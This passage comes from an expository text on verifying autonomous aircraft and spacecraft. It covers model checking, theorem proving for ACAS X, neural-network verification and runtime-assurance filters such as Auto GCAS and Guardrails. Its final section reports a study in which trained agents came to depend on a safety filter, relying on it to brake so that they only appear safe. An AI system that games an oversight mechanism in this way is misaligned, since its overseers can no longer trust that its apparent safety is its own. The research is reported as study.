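Q(s, π(s)) ≥ Q(s, a)

for every state s and every alternative a. These are inequalities, so they exclude some rewards and leave a whole range of others. A reward of zero everywhere always satisfies them, because every action then ties for best. Doubling a reward that fits gives another that fits.

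The survey drone's two routes, 100 minutes around the zone or 40 minutes along its edge, show why this matters. Suppose an observer watches only on windy days, when the shortcut carries a 10% risk of entering the zone, and sees the drone take the long route every time. At least four objectives explain this:

| Objective | Windy day, 10% risk | Calm day, 0.5% risk | Windy day, with a new safe route of 60 minutes |
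|---|---|---|---|
| Never risk entering the zone, then save time | Long route | Long route | New route |
| Save time, with a penalty of 10,000 for entering the zone | Long route | Shortcut | New route |
| Stay in the air as long as possible | Long route | Long route | Long route |
| No preference | Any route | Any route | Any route |

On the calm day, the drone with the penalty takes the shortcut because the cost function used earlier gives the shortcut a cost of 40 + 0.005 × 10,000 = 90, which is less than 100. Before that day, its flights look exactly like those of a drone with a real constraint. More varied observations rule out some possibilities, as the last two columns show, but still leave more than one. With a penalty of 20,000, the second drone would also take the long route on the calm day, and only an even smaller risk would reveal that it has a penalty rather than a constraint.

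Ng and Russell added their own preferences to choose among the rewards that fit the observed behaviour. They favoured rewards under which the observed actions beat the alternatives by the widest margin, and rewards with smaller values. These preferences are reasonable, but they are assumptions about what objectives tend to look like and can't be inferred from the behaviour.

Knowing the reward that engineers used to train a network doesn't show which objective it follows either. A network trained only on windy days could earn the maximum reward in training by always taking the long route, and its behaviour on other days could still match any of the four objectives.

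False beliefs make it even harder to infer an agent's objective from its behaviour, because behaviour depends on both beliefs and objectives. Schiaparelli's thrusters shut down 3.7 kilometres above the surface of Mars. An observer who assumed that the lander had computed its altitude correctly would have to conclude that its objective was to fall. Investigators could reject that explanation because the lander had transmitted data throughout its descent, which let them reconstruct the altitude its software had computed.

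## Proving the choices before flight

Watching an agent shows what it does in the situations that happen to arise. Engineers who have its program can also work out what it would do in every situation the program distinguishes. Model checking automates this and is the most common way of applying proof to robots. Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots*, surveyed 181 papers and counted 130 uses of model checking. Theorem proving, which derives a result by logical steps instead of examining cases one by one, appeared in 18.

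### A satellite with spare fuel lines

Dennis and colleagues applied model checking to software for small satellites that fly in formation in low Earth orbit. Each satellite has thrusters along three axes, and each thruster has two fuel lines. The satellite has to move to its place in the formation and, if a fuel line bursts, switch to the other one. The researchers had written this software and tested it in simulation and on a physical test rig before they began to check it.

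The researchers started by isolating the reasoning engine, the belief-desire-intention agent that makes the satellite's decisions. The agent receives only statements such as "thruster x is broken", which a separate program produces from the sensor readings. They could therefore replace the steering and route calculations with a small artificial environment that gives the agent such statements.

The researchers read the translating program's code to find out which statements the agent could receive. There were four kinds: the satellite is close to a given position, a given thruster is broken, a given thruster is using a given fuel line, and a route to a given position is ready. The agent passes routes on without examining them, so a single placeholder could stand for every possible route.

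The checker then explored the combinations. Each time the agent acts, the environment can send it different statements. An ordinary test would try one possibility, but the model checker runs the agent's program on a modified Java virtual machine that can go back and try the others. Suppose the agent requests a route to the middle of the formation. It may then receive the route, a statement that it is already close to the middle, both, or neither. The checker follows each of these branches until it reaches a state it has already visited. If a branch violates the requirement, the checker reports the steps that led to the violation.

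In the simplest case, the requirement was that the satellite eventually believes it is holding the middle position. No agent could guarantee this on every branch, because the route might never arrive. The researchers therefore stated two assumptions:

planning works: G(agent asks for route → F B has_route)

flying works: G(agent follows route → F B in_position)

They then checked this formula:

(planning works ∧ flying works) → F B holding_position

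A branch on which the route never arrives no longer counts as a failure by the agent, because it violates an assumption. With no thruster faults and no messages from other satellites, the check needed 33 states and took 10 seconds. The researchers also proved a weaker result without the assumption about planning: the satellite either comes to believe it is in position or never believes it has a route.

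The checks grew quickly once thrusters could fail. If every statement may be present or absent after each action, two statements give four combinations and eight give 256:

| Thrusters that may fail | Possible statements | Combinations after each action | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 4 | 33 | 10 seconds |
| x only | 4 | 16 | 2,890 | 7 minutes 19 seconds |
| x, y and z | 8 | 256 | 16,609 | 1 hour 18 minutes 42 seconds |

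The requirements also differ between the rows. When only thruster x could fail, the researchers proved that the satellite would still come to believe it was in position, but they had to assume that changing the fuel line eventually cures the fault and that a broken thruster never makes the satellite abandon the manoeuvre. Adding such assumptions for all three thrusters made the check too large to finish in a reasonable time. For three thrusters they therefore proved a much weaker result, which is that if planning works, the satellite will eventually believe either that it is in position or that it has a broken thruster.

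The checks exposed gaps in the program, and the researchers added plans to fill them. The program had no plan for a thruster breaking after the satellite had already given up on the manoeuvre, or for a repaired thruster being reported broken again. Earlier tests had used a "gremlin" program to cause hardware failures in simulation, and people had pushed the satellites on the test rig off course. Neither revealed these cases, because they occur only when information changes unusually fast. Dennis reports that a failed proof revealed another fault. If the satellite received a message to go somewhere else while it was recovering from a burst fuel line, it could try to move to two places at once.

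These results concern the satellite's beliefs, so engineers still have to check its routes, steering and sensors separately. Dennis and colleagues accept that probably nobody can guarantee that flying always works, so engineers would have to combine the proof with an estimate of how often flying fails.

Checking an agent can also reveal problems in the rules it must follow. Dennis describes an agent for an unmanned aircraft that researchers checked against three of Britain's Rules of the Air. One rule tells an aircraft to turn right if another approaches head-on, and another tells it to turn left near an aerodrome unless it has other instructions. An aircraft that meets another head-on near an aerodrome seems to fall under both. The researchers' formulas for the two rules are compatible only because the aerodrome rule is limited to turns made for navigation, so the agent must never treat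 a turn to avoid a collision as navigation. A human pilot would probably resolve the conflict without noticing it, but someone writing the formulas has to resolve it explicitly.

### The Remote Agent deadlock

In 1997, two years before Remote Agent flew on Deep Space 1, a group at NASA's Ames Research Center checked part of its executive, the program that carried out the plans. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, describes the work.

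The executive ran many tasks at once. A task that needed the camera on could lock that condition in a table, so that no other task would turn the camera off. A background program compared the table with the spacecraft's actual state. If a locked condition failed, this program was supposed to stop the tasks that relied on it. It slept when there was nothing to do, and any change was supposed to wake it.

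The researchers translated about 3,000 lines of the executive by hand into a 500-line model for SPIN, a model checker. This took about 12 person-weeks. They checked two requirements: that a task releases all its locks before it ends, and that if a locked condition fails, every task relying on it eventually stops. The longest run took 20 seconds. They found five errors, four of which violated a requirement and one of which only wasted time. The developers acknowledged that testing would not have found these errors.

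One of the errors was in the background program, and it depended on this order of events:

1. The program checks the table and finds nothing wrong.
2. It looks at a counter of changes, sees no new ones and decides to sleep.
3. A locked condition fails, and the counter goes up.
4. The program goes to sleep and misses the failure.

The failure can occur only in the brief gap between deciding to sleep and going to sleep. A test will hit that gap only by luck, whereas a model checker tries every possible order of events. As a simple repair, the researchers suggested preventing any interruption between reading the counter and going to sleep.

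Remote Agent took control of the spacecraft on 17 May 1999. By the next morning it had met 70% of the experiment's objectives, but then the executive stopped. Two of its tasks were deadlocked, each waiting for a signal that only the other could send. The cause was the same mistake in a different part of the executive. A signal had arrived after a task checked a counter for new signals but before the task began waiting, so the task missed it. More than 300 hours of testing on JPL's flight system testbed had never produced this fault. The team found the cause that day and met the remaining objectives in a six-hour run that Friday. The team also wrote a fix, but the mission decided not to send it because it had not been tested enough and the fault was very unlikely to recur.

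The deadlock was not a failure of model checking, because programmers wrote the faulty code after the 1997 check, which was meant to try out the method rather than approve the software. It does show that finding an error in one place won't keep programmers from repeating it elsewhere, unless someone checks the rest of the code for the same pattern.

After the deadlock, the Ames group tried to find the fault without being told where it was. Over a weekend, one team picked out about 700 lines of suspicious-looking code, and another modelled them and ran the checker, which reported the deadlock. The trial was not fully blind, because the group knew that the fault involved communication between the planner and the executive, and members of both teams recognised the pattern from 1997. It is good evidence that a checker can quickly confirm a suspicion, but weaker evidence that it would have found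 the fault in the whole program unaided.

### Safe regions for ACAS X

The executive's model had at most about 200,000 states, but ACAS X bases its advice on heights and speeds that vary continuously, and the larger of the two parts of its table has more than 38 million entries. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, used theorem proving instead. No advice can save two aircraft that are flying head-on and are already too close to manoeuvre, so they could not prove that ACAS X prevents every collision. They aimed to identify the situations in which each piece of advice is safe, and then check whether the table gives it only in those situations.

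They counted two aircraft as colliding if they come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Suppose an aircraft is descending at 1,500 feet a minute, or 25 feet a second, and ACAS X advises the pilot to climb at the same rate. If the pilot responds at once with an upward acceleration of a quarter of gravity, about 8 feet per second squared, the aircraft keeps sinking until its descent has stopped. In that time it loses

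v² / 2a = 25² / (2 × 8) ≈ 39 feet

and then it climbs. If the other aircraft is flying level more than 139 feet below the starting height, the two will always be more than 100 feet apart vertically, and the advice is safe no matter when they pass. If the other aircraft is only 120 feet below, the vertical gap could shrink to 81 feet, so the advice is safe only if the aircraft are more than 500 feet apart horizontally while the gap is that small. All the positions from which the other aircraft cannot cause a collision make up the safe region for that advice.

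The researchers described the encounter with differential equations for the flight and separate steps for the advice. Their theorem has this form:

safe → [(advise; fly)*] apart

The theorem means that if the other aircraft starts in the safe region for the current advice, the two aircraft stay apart through any number of rounds of advising and flying. ACAS X may give new advice only if that advice is also safe when given. The researchers proved the theorem with KeYmaera, a program that checks every step of a proof. Because the proof uses symbols instead of particular heights and speeds, it covers infinitely many encounters and remains valid when the designers change the table.

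The conditions are strict:

- The system knows both aircraft's positions and speeds exactly.
- The other aircraft flies in a straight line at constant speed.
- The aircraft receiving the advice doesn't turn or change its horizontal speed.
- The pilot starts to comply within five seconds, with at least a quarter of gravity, or within three seconds and with a third of gravity if the advice strengthens an earlier advisory.

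The researchers had to treat "Clear of conflict" separately because it leaves the pilot free to climb or descend. They counted it as safe only if some other advice would still be safe one second later, when ACAS X can next advise the pilot.

The researchers then compared the safe regions with the advice in the table. They proved that parts of the table were safe, but found other situations in which following its advice could lead to a collision. They passed these counterexamples to the ACAS X developers, with whom they were working. The counterexamples are warnings that need investigation, because the analysis rejected any advice that would not remain safe indefinitely, even where ACAS X would have strengthened or reversed it in time. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* extends the method to take later advice into account, and *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne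 Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* treats the encounter as a game in which the other aircraft can make its own decisions.

### Proofs about neural networks

A proof about a table doesn't carry over to a neural network that replaces it, because the network only approximates the table. In 2017 Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues published *Reluplex*, a method for proving properties of a network directly, and tried it on 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for uncrewed aircraft.

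The method applies to networks built from rectified linear units. Such a neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs either that sum or zero, whichever is larger. It is therefore either "on", passing the sum along, or "off". An invented network with two of these neurons shows how a proof can work. Its input x is the distance to another aircraft in kilometres, and it alerts the pilot if y is above zero:

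y = max(0, 3 − x) − max(0, 2x − 4)

Suppose the network must alert at every distance up to 2.5 kilometres. From 0 to 2 kilometres the second neuron is off, so y is 3 − x, which is never less than 1, and the network always alerts. From 2 to 2.5 kilometres both neurons are on, so y is 7 − 3x, which falls below zero before x reaches 2.5. At 2.4 kilometres, for example, y is −0.2 and the network does not alert. Tests at 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 kilometres would miss this failure.

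Once each neuron is fixed as on or off, the network reduces to linear formulas, and standard methods can check the requirement exactly. But each ACAS Xu network had 300 such neurons, which allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations (a 91-digit number), too many to check one by one. Reluplex avoids most of them. It ignores the on-off rule at first and splits a neuron into two cases only when it cannot satisfy the rule any other way.

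The researchers proved that most of the networks do not output "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. They found counterexamples to some other requirements, and some runs timed out. These networks were about ten times as large as any that earlier methods had verified.

By 2025, proofs of that size had become routine. VNN-COMP, an annual competition between verification tools, has kept the ACAS Xu networks as a standard benchmark, and the leading tools settle most questions about them within two minutes. Tools can also handle some image-recognition networks with millions of weights, but usually only for narrow questions, such as whether tiny changes to one picture could change the network's output.

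A requirement on a single decision is much easier to prove than one on a whole manoeuvre. InnoCube's network has 192 neurons in its three layers, fewer than an ACAS Xu network, but its operators want to know whether the satellite will end up pointing at its target. In the first test, the turn took 114 seconds, with one decision a second. A proof about the whole turn would therefore have to cover 114 uses of the network, or nearly 22,000 neurons, along with the satellite's motion between decisions. Any uncertainty about the starting position or the wheels could also grow from one step to the next. This helps to explain why Hobbs and colleagues still considered such proofs impractical for complex spacecraft control in 2026.

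One way round the problem is to prove a weaker claim that covers whole encounters. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) divides the possible situations into small cells and uses a verification tool to find every piece of advice the network could give in each cell. It then calculates the probability of a collision as if the network always gave the worst of that advice. The true probability can't be higher than the result, provided the model of the aircraft's motion is right. However, the number of cells multiplies with each added variable, as the size of the ACAS X table does.

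Azaiez and colleagues found only 31 papers between 2007 and 2024 that applied formal methods to robots with learned parts, although the number has been rising since 2018.

### What a proof rests on

Each of these results shows that a certain model has a certain property for certain inputs. The result applies to a vehicle only if the property is the right one, the model is accurate, the inputs include those the vehicle will encounter, and the flight software matches the software or model that was checked.

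The property being proved can be too weak. The second requirement on the Remote Agent executive was that tasks "eventually" stop when a condition they rely on fails, so a task that ran for another hour before stopping would satisfy it. Likewise, two aircraft that pass 101 feet apart vertically count as a success under the ACAS X theorem.

Model checking gives stronger evidence that a program is wrong than that it is right, because the model may leave out errors that are in the program. Havelund and colleagues simplified the executive informally and limited the number of tasks in their model, and they acknowledge that they may have lost errors by doing so. When SPIN reported an error, they could look for it in the original code, and every error they found in the model was there too. When a checker reports no errors, there is no comparable way to find out what the model left out.

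The inputs may not include what happens in flight. On the satellite, people selected the statements by hand, and Dennis and colleagues want to automate that step so that nobody overlooks one. The ACAS X proof assumes that the pilot follows its advice, but one of the crews at Überlingen did not follow TCAS's. Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024), in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, point out that engineers cannot model conditions they do not know about, so they have to rely on their expectations of what could happen. Leahy and colleagues want vehicles to detect when their models no longer fit the world, and think existing monitoring methods were not designed for this.

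The satellite study matched the flight software most closely, because the checker ran the agent's actual program. For ACAS X, the researchers compared the safe regions with the table's entries. The advice in flight also depends on interpolation and extra penalties, and the comparison ignored those penalties. Proofs about networks often treat numbers as exact, although flight computers round them. Rounding can change the advice when two options have nearly equal scores, much as tiny differences between processors changed the results of Lockheed Martin's dogfighting agent.

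A model that matches the software when it is checked can also stop matching when the software changes. The Remote Agent fault was in code written after the researchers did their check, and retraining InnoCube's network to respect a new speed limit would have made any proof about the old network obsolete. Engineers therefore need checks that they can repeat after every change, which is hard if each check requires 12 person-weeks of translation. The Ames group reached the same conclusion and built a tool, Java PathFinder, to translate programs automatically. The checker in the satellite study is built on a later version of that tool.

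### Whether the method can grow

Critics of model checking object that the number of states grows too fast for real vehicles. Ten yes-or-no inputs give 1,024 combinations after each action, and twenty give more than a million. The satellite's agent had a short program and only a few inputs, yet a check with three unreliable thrusters took over an hour and proved little. Dennis and colleagues themselves say that their technology is very slow and that this limits its uses.

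Their main reply is that engineers should check only the decision-making program and give it few inputs, as on the satellite. This works well for vehicles where that program is separate, but the proof doesn't cover the program that translates the sensor readings.

Faster tools help too. Dennis, Fisher and Webster (2013) extended their checker to export agent programs to SPIN and to Prism, a checker that handles probabilities. They argue that this makes checking more efficient and lets engineers state a wider range of requirements. But if each new input doubles the number of combinations, a tool a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more inputs in the same time.

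Engineers could also save time by excluding combinations that make no physical sense, but this could remove cases like the negative altitude that Schiaparelli's software calculated. In a related study of a car's cruise control, Dennis and colleagues let the checker explore cases in which the driver was braking and accelerating at once. They note that it is debatable whether such cases are superfluous, since a faulty sensor could report them.

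Theorem proving, which the ACAS X work used, avoids enumerating states but requires expert labour and simpler assumptions about flight. Azaiez and colleagues suggest that the growth in the number of states may be one reason researchers have turned to theorem proving more often in recent years. They also found 31 papers that combined different formal methods, an approach that lets engineers use each method where it works best.

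The objection is convincing against trying to prove a whole vehicle correct, but much weaker against checking a small program that makes critical choices. An hour on a laptop is little effort compared with losing a spacecraft, and a few thousand lines of the Remote Agent executive contained errors worth finding. Deciding what to check is harder, since the fault that stopped Remote Agent was in a part that nobody had checked. Planners that search for new schedules are still especially difficult to verify, and Leahy and colleagues list them among the kinds of software that need new verification techniques. Checking one finished plan against its constraints is far easier than proving that a planner will never produce a bad one, but the vehicle then has to do the checking itself after launch.

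## Limiting the actions in flight

Runtime assurance moves this checking on board the vehicle. It monitors a controller in operation and changes or replaces its commands before the vehicle breaks a limit. The software checks what a command would do to the vehicle, regardless of how the controller produced it, so the check stays valid when engineers retrain the controller, unlike a proof about one version of a network.

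### Keeping a way out

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual parts of a run time assurance system. The primary controller performs the task, and may be a neural network, a complicated program or a human pilot. Engineers don't have to verify it fully. The backup controller is simpler and only has to bring the vehicle back to a safe condition. A monitor checks whether the primary controller's commands would leave the backup able to do this, and decision logic determines which command reaches the engines and control surfaces.

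A common rule for intervening runs many times a second:

1. The primary controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts where the vehicle would be a moment later if it obeyed.
3. From that predicted state, the monitor simulates the backup controller's recovery.
4. If the recovery stays within every limit and ends in a condition the vehicle can hold indefinitely, the command goes through. Otherwise the backup controller takes over.

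The monitor allows a command only if it has found a recovery from the state the command leads to, so it has a recovery ready when the next command fails the check. The recovery must end in a state the vehicle can safely stay in, because avoiding one obstacle is little use if the vehicle hits another ten seconds later. An aeroplane can't stop as a car can, so its recovery might end in a circle at constant height. A spacecraft's recovery might end in an orbit that keeps clear of a neighbouring spacecraft.

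The monitor simulates each recovery before relying on it, so even the backup controller can be unverified. If the backup controller fails to find a new recovery, the vehicle follows the last one that passed the simulation. The monitor and the decision logic must still be correct.

### The safe set

A vehicle can obey a limit now and still be bound to break it. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving towards it at 100 miles an hour. The car hasn't hit the wall, but its brakes can no longer prevent that. The states that obey the limits form the constraint set. The safe set is the part of the constraint set from which the vehicle can go on obeying them, and it has to be forward invariant, which means that a vehicle that starts inside it never leaves:

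x(t₀) ∈ S ⇒ x(t) ∈ S for every t ≥ t₀

Here x is the vehicle's state and S is the safe set. Whether S is forward invariant depends on the controller as well as the vehicle. For example, a distance that is safe for a driver who brakes hard can be unsafe for one who brakes gently.

Engineers often describe the safe set with a safety function, h, which is zero or positive inside the set and negative outside. Suppose an aircraft is descending at 50 metres a second towards a floor, a height it must not go below. It recovers by pulling up at 10 metres per second squared, but the pull-up takes effect only after half a second. The aircraft loses 50 × 0.5 = 25 metres during the delay and 50² / (2 × 10) = 125 metres while it stops descending, a total of 150 metres. At this speed, h is therefore the height above the floor minus 150 metres. At 120 metres above the floor, the aircraft is still in the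 constraint set, but it has left the safe set and will go through the floor.

This example is simple enough for one formula to describe the whole safe set. For a real aircraft, engineers may find no such formula, or only one that excludes many safe states. Simulating the recovery during flight avoids this problem, because the monitor only has to check whether the current state is safe. But the simulation takes computing power, and its predictions become less reliable the further ahead they extend.

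### Switching, optimising and blending

The simplest way to intervene is to switch to the backup controller at the last safe moment. This keeps the primary controller in charge for as long as possible, but the change can be abrupt. If the system returns control as soon as the danger passes, the primary controller may steer the vehicle straight back toward the limit, and the two will alternate rapidly, which engineers call chattering. One remedy is to keep the backup in control until the vehicle meets a separate condition for returning control.

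An optimisation-based filter looks for the command closest to the primary controller's command among those that satisfy a safety condition. The condition usually limits how fast the vehicle may approach the edge of the safe set. For the descending aircraft, the condition might be that h cannot shrink by more than half its value each second.

Blending mixes the two controllers' commands. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, use this law:

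u = (1 − λ)u_desired + λu_backup

λ = exp(−β max(0, h))

The aircraft receives the command u, and λ is the backup controller's share of it. The share is close to 0 when the margin h is large and rises to 1 as h falls to zero, with the constant β setting how quickly it grows. In this law, h is the smallest margin along the predicted recovery, so an aircraft in a steep dive has a smaller h than one in level flight at the same height.

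With β at 0.02 per metre, the descending aircraft has an h of 100 metres when it is 250 metres above the floor, so λ is exp(−2), or 0.14. At 170 metres λ is 0.67, and at 150 metres it is 1. Suppose the pilot wants to continue the descent at a steady speed, which means an upward acceleration of zero. The table shows the acceleration that each method would command instead, in metres per second squared, if the aircraft were still descending at 50 metres a second:

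| Height above the floor | Switching | Optimisation | Blending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 metres | 0 | 0 | 1.4 |
| 170 metres | 0 | 8 | 6.7 |
| 150 metres | 10 | 10 | 10 |

At 170 metres, h is 20 metres and may shrink by at most 10 metres a second. It would shrink by 50 metres a second in a steady descent and not at all in a full pull-up, so the optimisation-based filter commands 8, which is four-fifths of a full pull-up.

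Blending needs less computation than optimisation, which must calculate how each command would change h and then solve a small mathematical problem at every step. But blending interferes earlier. At 250 metres it already adds a pull-up that the aircraft doesn't need, and it mixes in the backup command even when the pilot's own command is safe. Raising β to 0.05 would cut the backup's share at 250 metres to less than 1%, but the share would rise much more steeply near the floor.

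### Pulling an F-16 away from the ground

In May 2016, a student pilot flying an F-16 over the Arizona desert passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, ordered him by radio three times to recover. Around the time of the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the aircraft level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

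Auto GCAS, which entered service on F-16s in the autumn of 2014, uses switching. It predicts the path of one fixed manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a pull-up at five times the force of gravity, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain plus a safety buffer. If the path meets the buffered terrain, the system takes control until the aircraft is clear. The designers chose a fixed manoeuvre over a path calculated for each emergency because they could verify the manoeuvre in advance and pilots already knew it from training.

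Hobbs and colleagues list the system's main requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last because a sudden pull-up can itself cause an accident, for instance during aerial refuelling, and because pilots can turn the system off if it interferes too often. One pilot told researchers they would probably turn it off after a single unnecessary pull-up, and it could then no longer prevent collisions.

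To decide how late an automatic recovery should begin, researchers in 1995 had pilots fly towards the ground at various angles and speeds and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, engineers decided that a recovery would not count as a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. At 50 metres a second, an aircraft travels 75 metres in that time, so in the simplified example a recovery that began more than 225 metres above the floor would be a nuisance. For low flying, pilots can select a mode with smaller buffers, which gives them less protection.

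The 2016 rescue shows that the design can save a pilot who can do nothing to help, but one rescue is little evidence of how often the system would miss a real danger. Hobbs and colleagues also report that test pilots trusted the system more once they knew it was 98% reliable. However, a single percentage doesn't distinguish missed collisions from false alarms, which have very different consequences.

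### Guardrails on the X-62A

The blending law comes from Guardrails, which Singletary and colleagues tested on the X-62A, the modified F-16 that AI agents have also flown in air combat. The five test flights took place at Edwards Air Force Base in California between 9 and 20 September 2024 and covered 14 test points. Guardrails can in principle supervise an AI agent, but in these tests a human pilot flew the aircraft and was told to try to break the limits. The backup manoeuvre was a 180-degree turn at constant height.

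In one test the aircraft had to stay between 18,700 and 22,700 feet. The pilot tried to climb through the ceiling and then descend through the floor, but Guardrails kept the aircraft within those limits. The backup controller's share stayed below 1, so the pilot always kept some control, and the share fell quickly when he turned away from a limit. But while he pushed against a limit, the aircraft bounced gently up and down as the share rose and fell. Giving the backup more authority would have reduced the bouncing, but the designers preferred to leave the pilot more authority. Guardrails also began to act quite far from the floor, as blending does in the simplified example.

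In another test, the pilot flew straight at a geofence, the boundary of a closed area. Guardrails turned the aircraft parallel to the boundary. For about 25 seconds the pilot tried to roll towards the closed area, but the backup controller had nearly all the authority and held the aircraft on its course. Later tests combined the geofence with limits on height and load.

Singletary and colleagues report success on all 14 test points, but the aircraft didn't stay strictly within every limit. The load factor, which measures the force on the aircraft and pilot as a multiple of gravity, was supposed to stay between 0.2 and 4. Guardrails never commanded more than 4, but the measured load factor exceeded 4 by fractions of a unit. The team had capped only the command, assuming the aircraft's response would rise smoothly towards the commanded value and never pass it, but the real response was more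 complicated and overshot.

A pilot deliberately trying to break the limits tests a filter hard, but an AI agent might test it in other ways, such as by changing its commands faster than a human hand can. The limits were also well chosen for testing, because an aircraft could drop below 18,700 feet without hitting anything.

The level turn suited these tests because it satisfied both the height limits and the geofence. With other combinations of limits, there may be no manoeuvre that satisfies them all. Hobbs and colleagues describe a design that has a separate monitor and recovery for each danger and deals with the most urgent danger first, as a pilot would. If the ground and a geofence are both close, such a system might pull up and cross the geofence. A combined system could look for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it costs more and takes longer to develop. With either design, people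 have to rank the limits in advance, as the survey drone's operator had to rank its objectives.

### When the model or the sensors are wrong

A filter can work as its designers intended while the vehicle still breaks a limit, as the load limit shows. A safe set is only known to be safe for a model of the vehicle. The model behind Guardrails treats the aircraft as a single point, ignores wind and assumes that the nose always points exactly along the flight path.

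Small errors in the model use up the margin quickly. If the aircraft in the simplified example can pull up at only 8 metres per second squared instead of 10, it needs 181 metres to recover, and a switch at 150 metres would take it 31 metres below the floor. With the original pull-up but a delay of one second instead of half a second, it needs 175 metres. An altimeter that reads 30 metres too high makes the backup start 30 metres too low. If all three errors occur together, the system has to begin the recovery at an indicated height of about 236 metres.

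One answer is for the monitor to simulate every path the recovery might take, given limits on wind, delay and other uncertainties, and accept a command only if all of them stay clear. This restores the guarantee as long as the real errors stay within those limits. But wider limits make the system intervene earlier, and in this example it would now act above the 225 metres at which Auto GCAS's designers would start to consider it a nuisance.

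Larger sensor faults need more than a margin, because no reasonable margin would have covered Schiaparelli's altitude error of several kilometres. DART's collision avoidance was in effect a form of runtime assurance, but it failed because it used the same faulty estimate as the guidance. Auto GCAS guards against such faults by testing its own hardware, software and incoming data, and it doesn't activate if a subsystem it relies on has failed. Without these tests, a faulty navigation unit could cause it to roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

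But refusing to act on bad data leaves the aircraft without protection. That may be acceptable if an alert pilot is on board to take over. An aircraft with no pilot needs a fallback that doesn't depend on the failed sensor.

### Staying safe without reaching the goal

The most important objection to runtime assurance is that a vehicle can stay within every limit and still achieve nothing. For example, a survey drone would never trigger a filter if it stayed on the ground, or if it circled safely until its battery was low and then returned without taking any pictures.

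In the drone's mission, a monitor can predict and prevent a violation of G ¬zone ("always stay out of the zone"). But no single step violates F photo ("eventually take the picture"), so a monitor that waits for a violation of that goal will never intervene.

A limited battery changes this, because the goal eventually becomes impossible to reach. The survey drone's plan leaves it only 5 units above its reserve. Circling near home uses one unit a minute, so if the drone circles for more than five minutes, it can no longer complete the mission. A monitor that accounts for the mission can reject the command that would use up the last of the spare energy, while one that checks only the zone and the reserve would let the drone go on circling.

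Hobbs and colleagues describe an uncrewed aircraft with a monitor and a backup at every level, from the control surfaces up to mission planning. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, tested a mission-level monitor in a simulator of motorway traffic. The car had to pass certain checkpoints, keep out of restricted areas and reach its destination on a limited fuel budget. The tests included deliberately faulty commands, such as one to skip a checkpoint. The monitor predicted several steps ahead before the car carried out a command, and rejected any that would make the driving unsafe or the mission impossible.

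Without any filter, the car completed 44% of 108 missions. Filters that checked only whether the car was driving safely detected none of the mission faults, and the success rate stayed between 40% and 48%. With the mission-level monitor, the success rate rose to 73%, and the share of missions in which the car entered a restricted area fell from 31% to 15%. A monitor that checked only the current state of the mission detected many of the faults, but usually too late, so the success rate stayed at 44%.

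Success rose from 52% when the monitor predicted one step to 72% when it predicted four, but predicting eight steps added almost nothing. In runs without faults, the monitor also rejected between 1% and 11% of good commands, depending on how many steps it predicted. These rejection rates rose and fall without a clear pattern, so there may have been too few runs to show how they relate to the number of steps.

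In all 30 of the failed missions that Tsai and Hariri analysed, the fallback activated but wasn't enough. It kept the car in its lane and slowed it down, which often helps to avoid a collision but doesn't bring the car back to a checkpoint it has missed. They conclude that the main weakness was in recovering from faults rather than detecting them. This is largely convincing, although the monitor detected the mission fault late or not at all in nine of the 30 cases. In 24 cases the car also broke a safe-driving limit, so the system didn't reliably enforce even the limits that ordinary filters cover.

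The experiment supports the objection to filters as engineers usually build them, but it also shows that a mission-level monitor can address part of that objection. The monitor works only for goals that can become impossible in a way it can predict, and it needs a backup plan that can still achieve something. For the survey drone, the backup might be a shorter flight to a second site that the operator has already approved. The method doesn't work for a goal with neither a deadline nor a limit on resources. It also can't correct a badly written goal. If a picture of fog counts as success, the monitor will protect the drone's ability to take a picture even when the picture would show only fog.

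A filter can also work against the goal. If the commanders of a reconnaissance mission value the images above the aircraft's survival, a filter that always saves the aircraft enforces the wrong priority. The Auto GCAS mode for low flying addresses a mild version of this conflict by letting the pilot accept more risk for the mission.

### Agents that rely on the filter

An agent trained with a filter may come to depend on it. In a simulated docking task, for example, a filter might enforce a speed limit that falls as the spacecraft approaches its target. The agent can then learn to thrust towards the target and rely on the filter to brake, so its flights look safe even though it has not learned to dock safely.

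In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance …*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 agents to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. They varied the run time assurance filter and the training method, repeated each combination with ten random starting points, and tested the agents with the filter on and off. They counted an agent as dependent on the filter if its performance dropped significantly without it.

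Agents sometimes became dependent on the filter. In one set of two-dimensional docking tests, agents succeeded 92% of the time with the filter and 34% without it. Agents that balanced the pendulum did equally well with or without it. Even within one set-up, whether an agent became dependent varied with the random starting point.

Subtracting points whenever the filter intervened made agents less likely to depend on it, but the results varied. In two-dimensional docking, the penalty raised the success rate from 34% to 46% with the filter off, but lowered it from 92% to 73% with the filter on. In three dimensions, agents trained with the penalty succeeded 89% of the time with the filter and 92% without it. The agents that performed best without a filter had usually trained without one, losing points when they broke the limits. That training method suits a simulator, where a crash does no damage,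 but not a real spacecraft.

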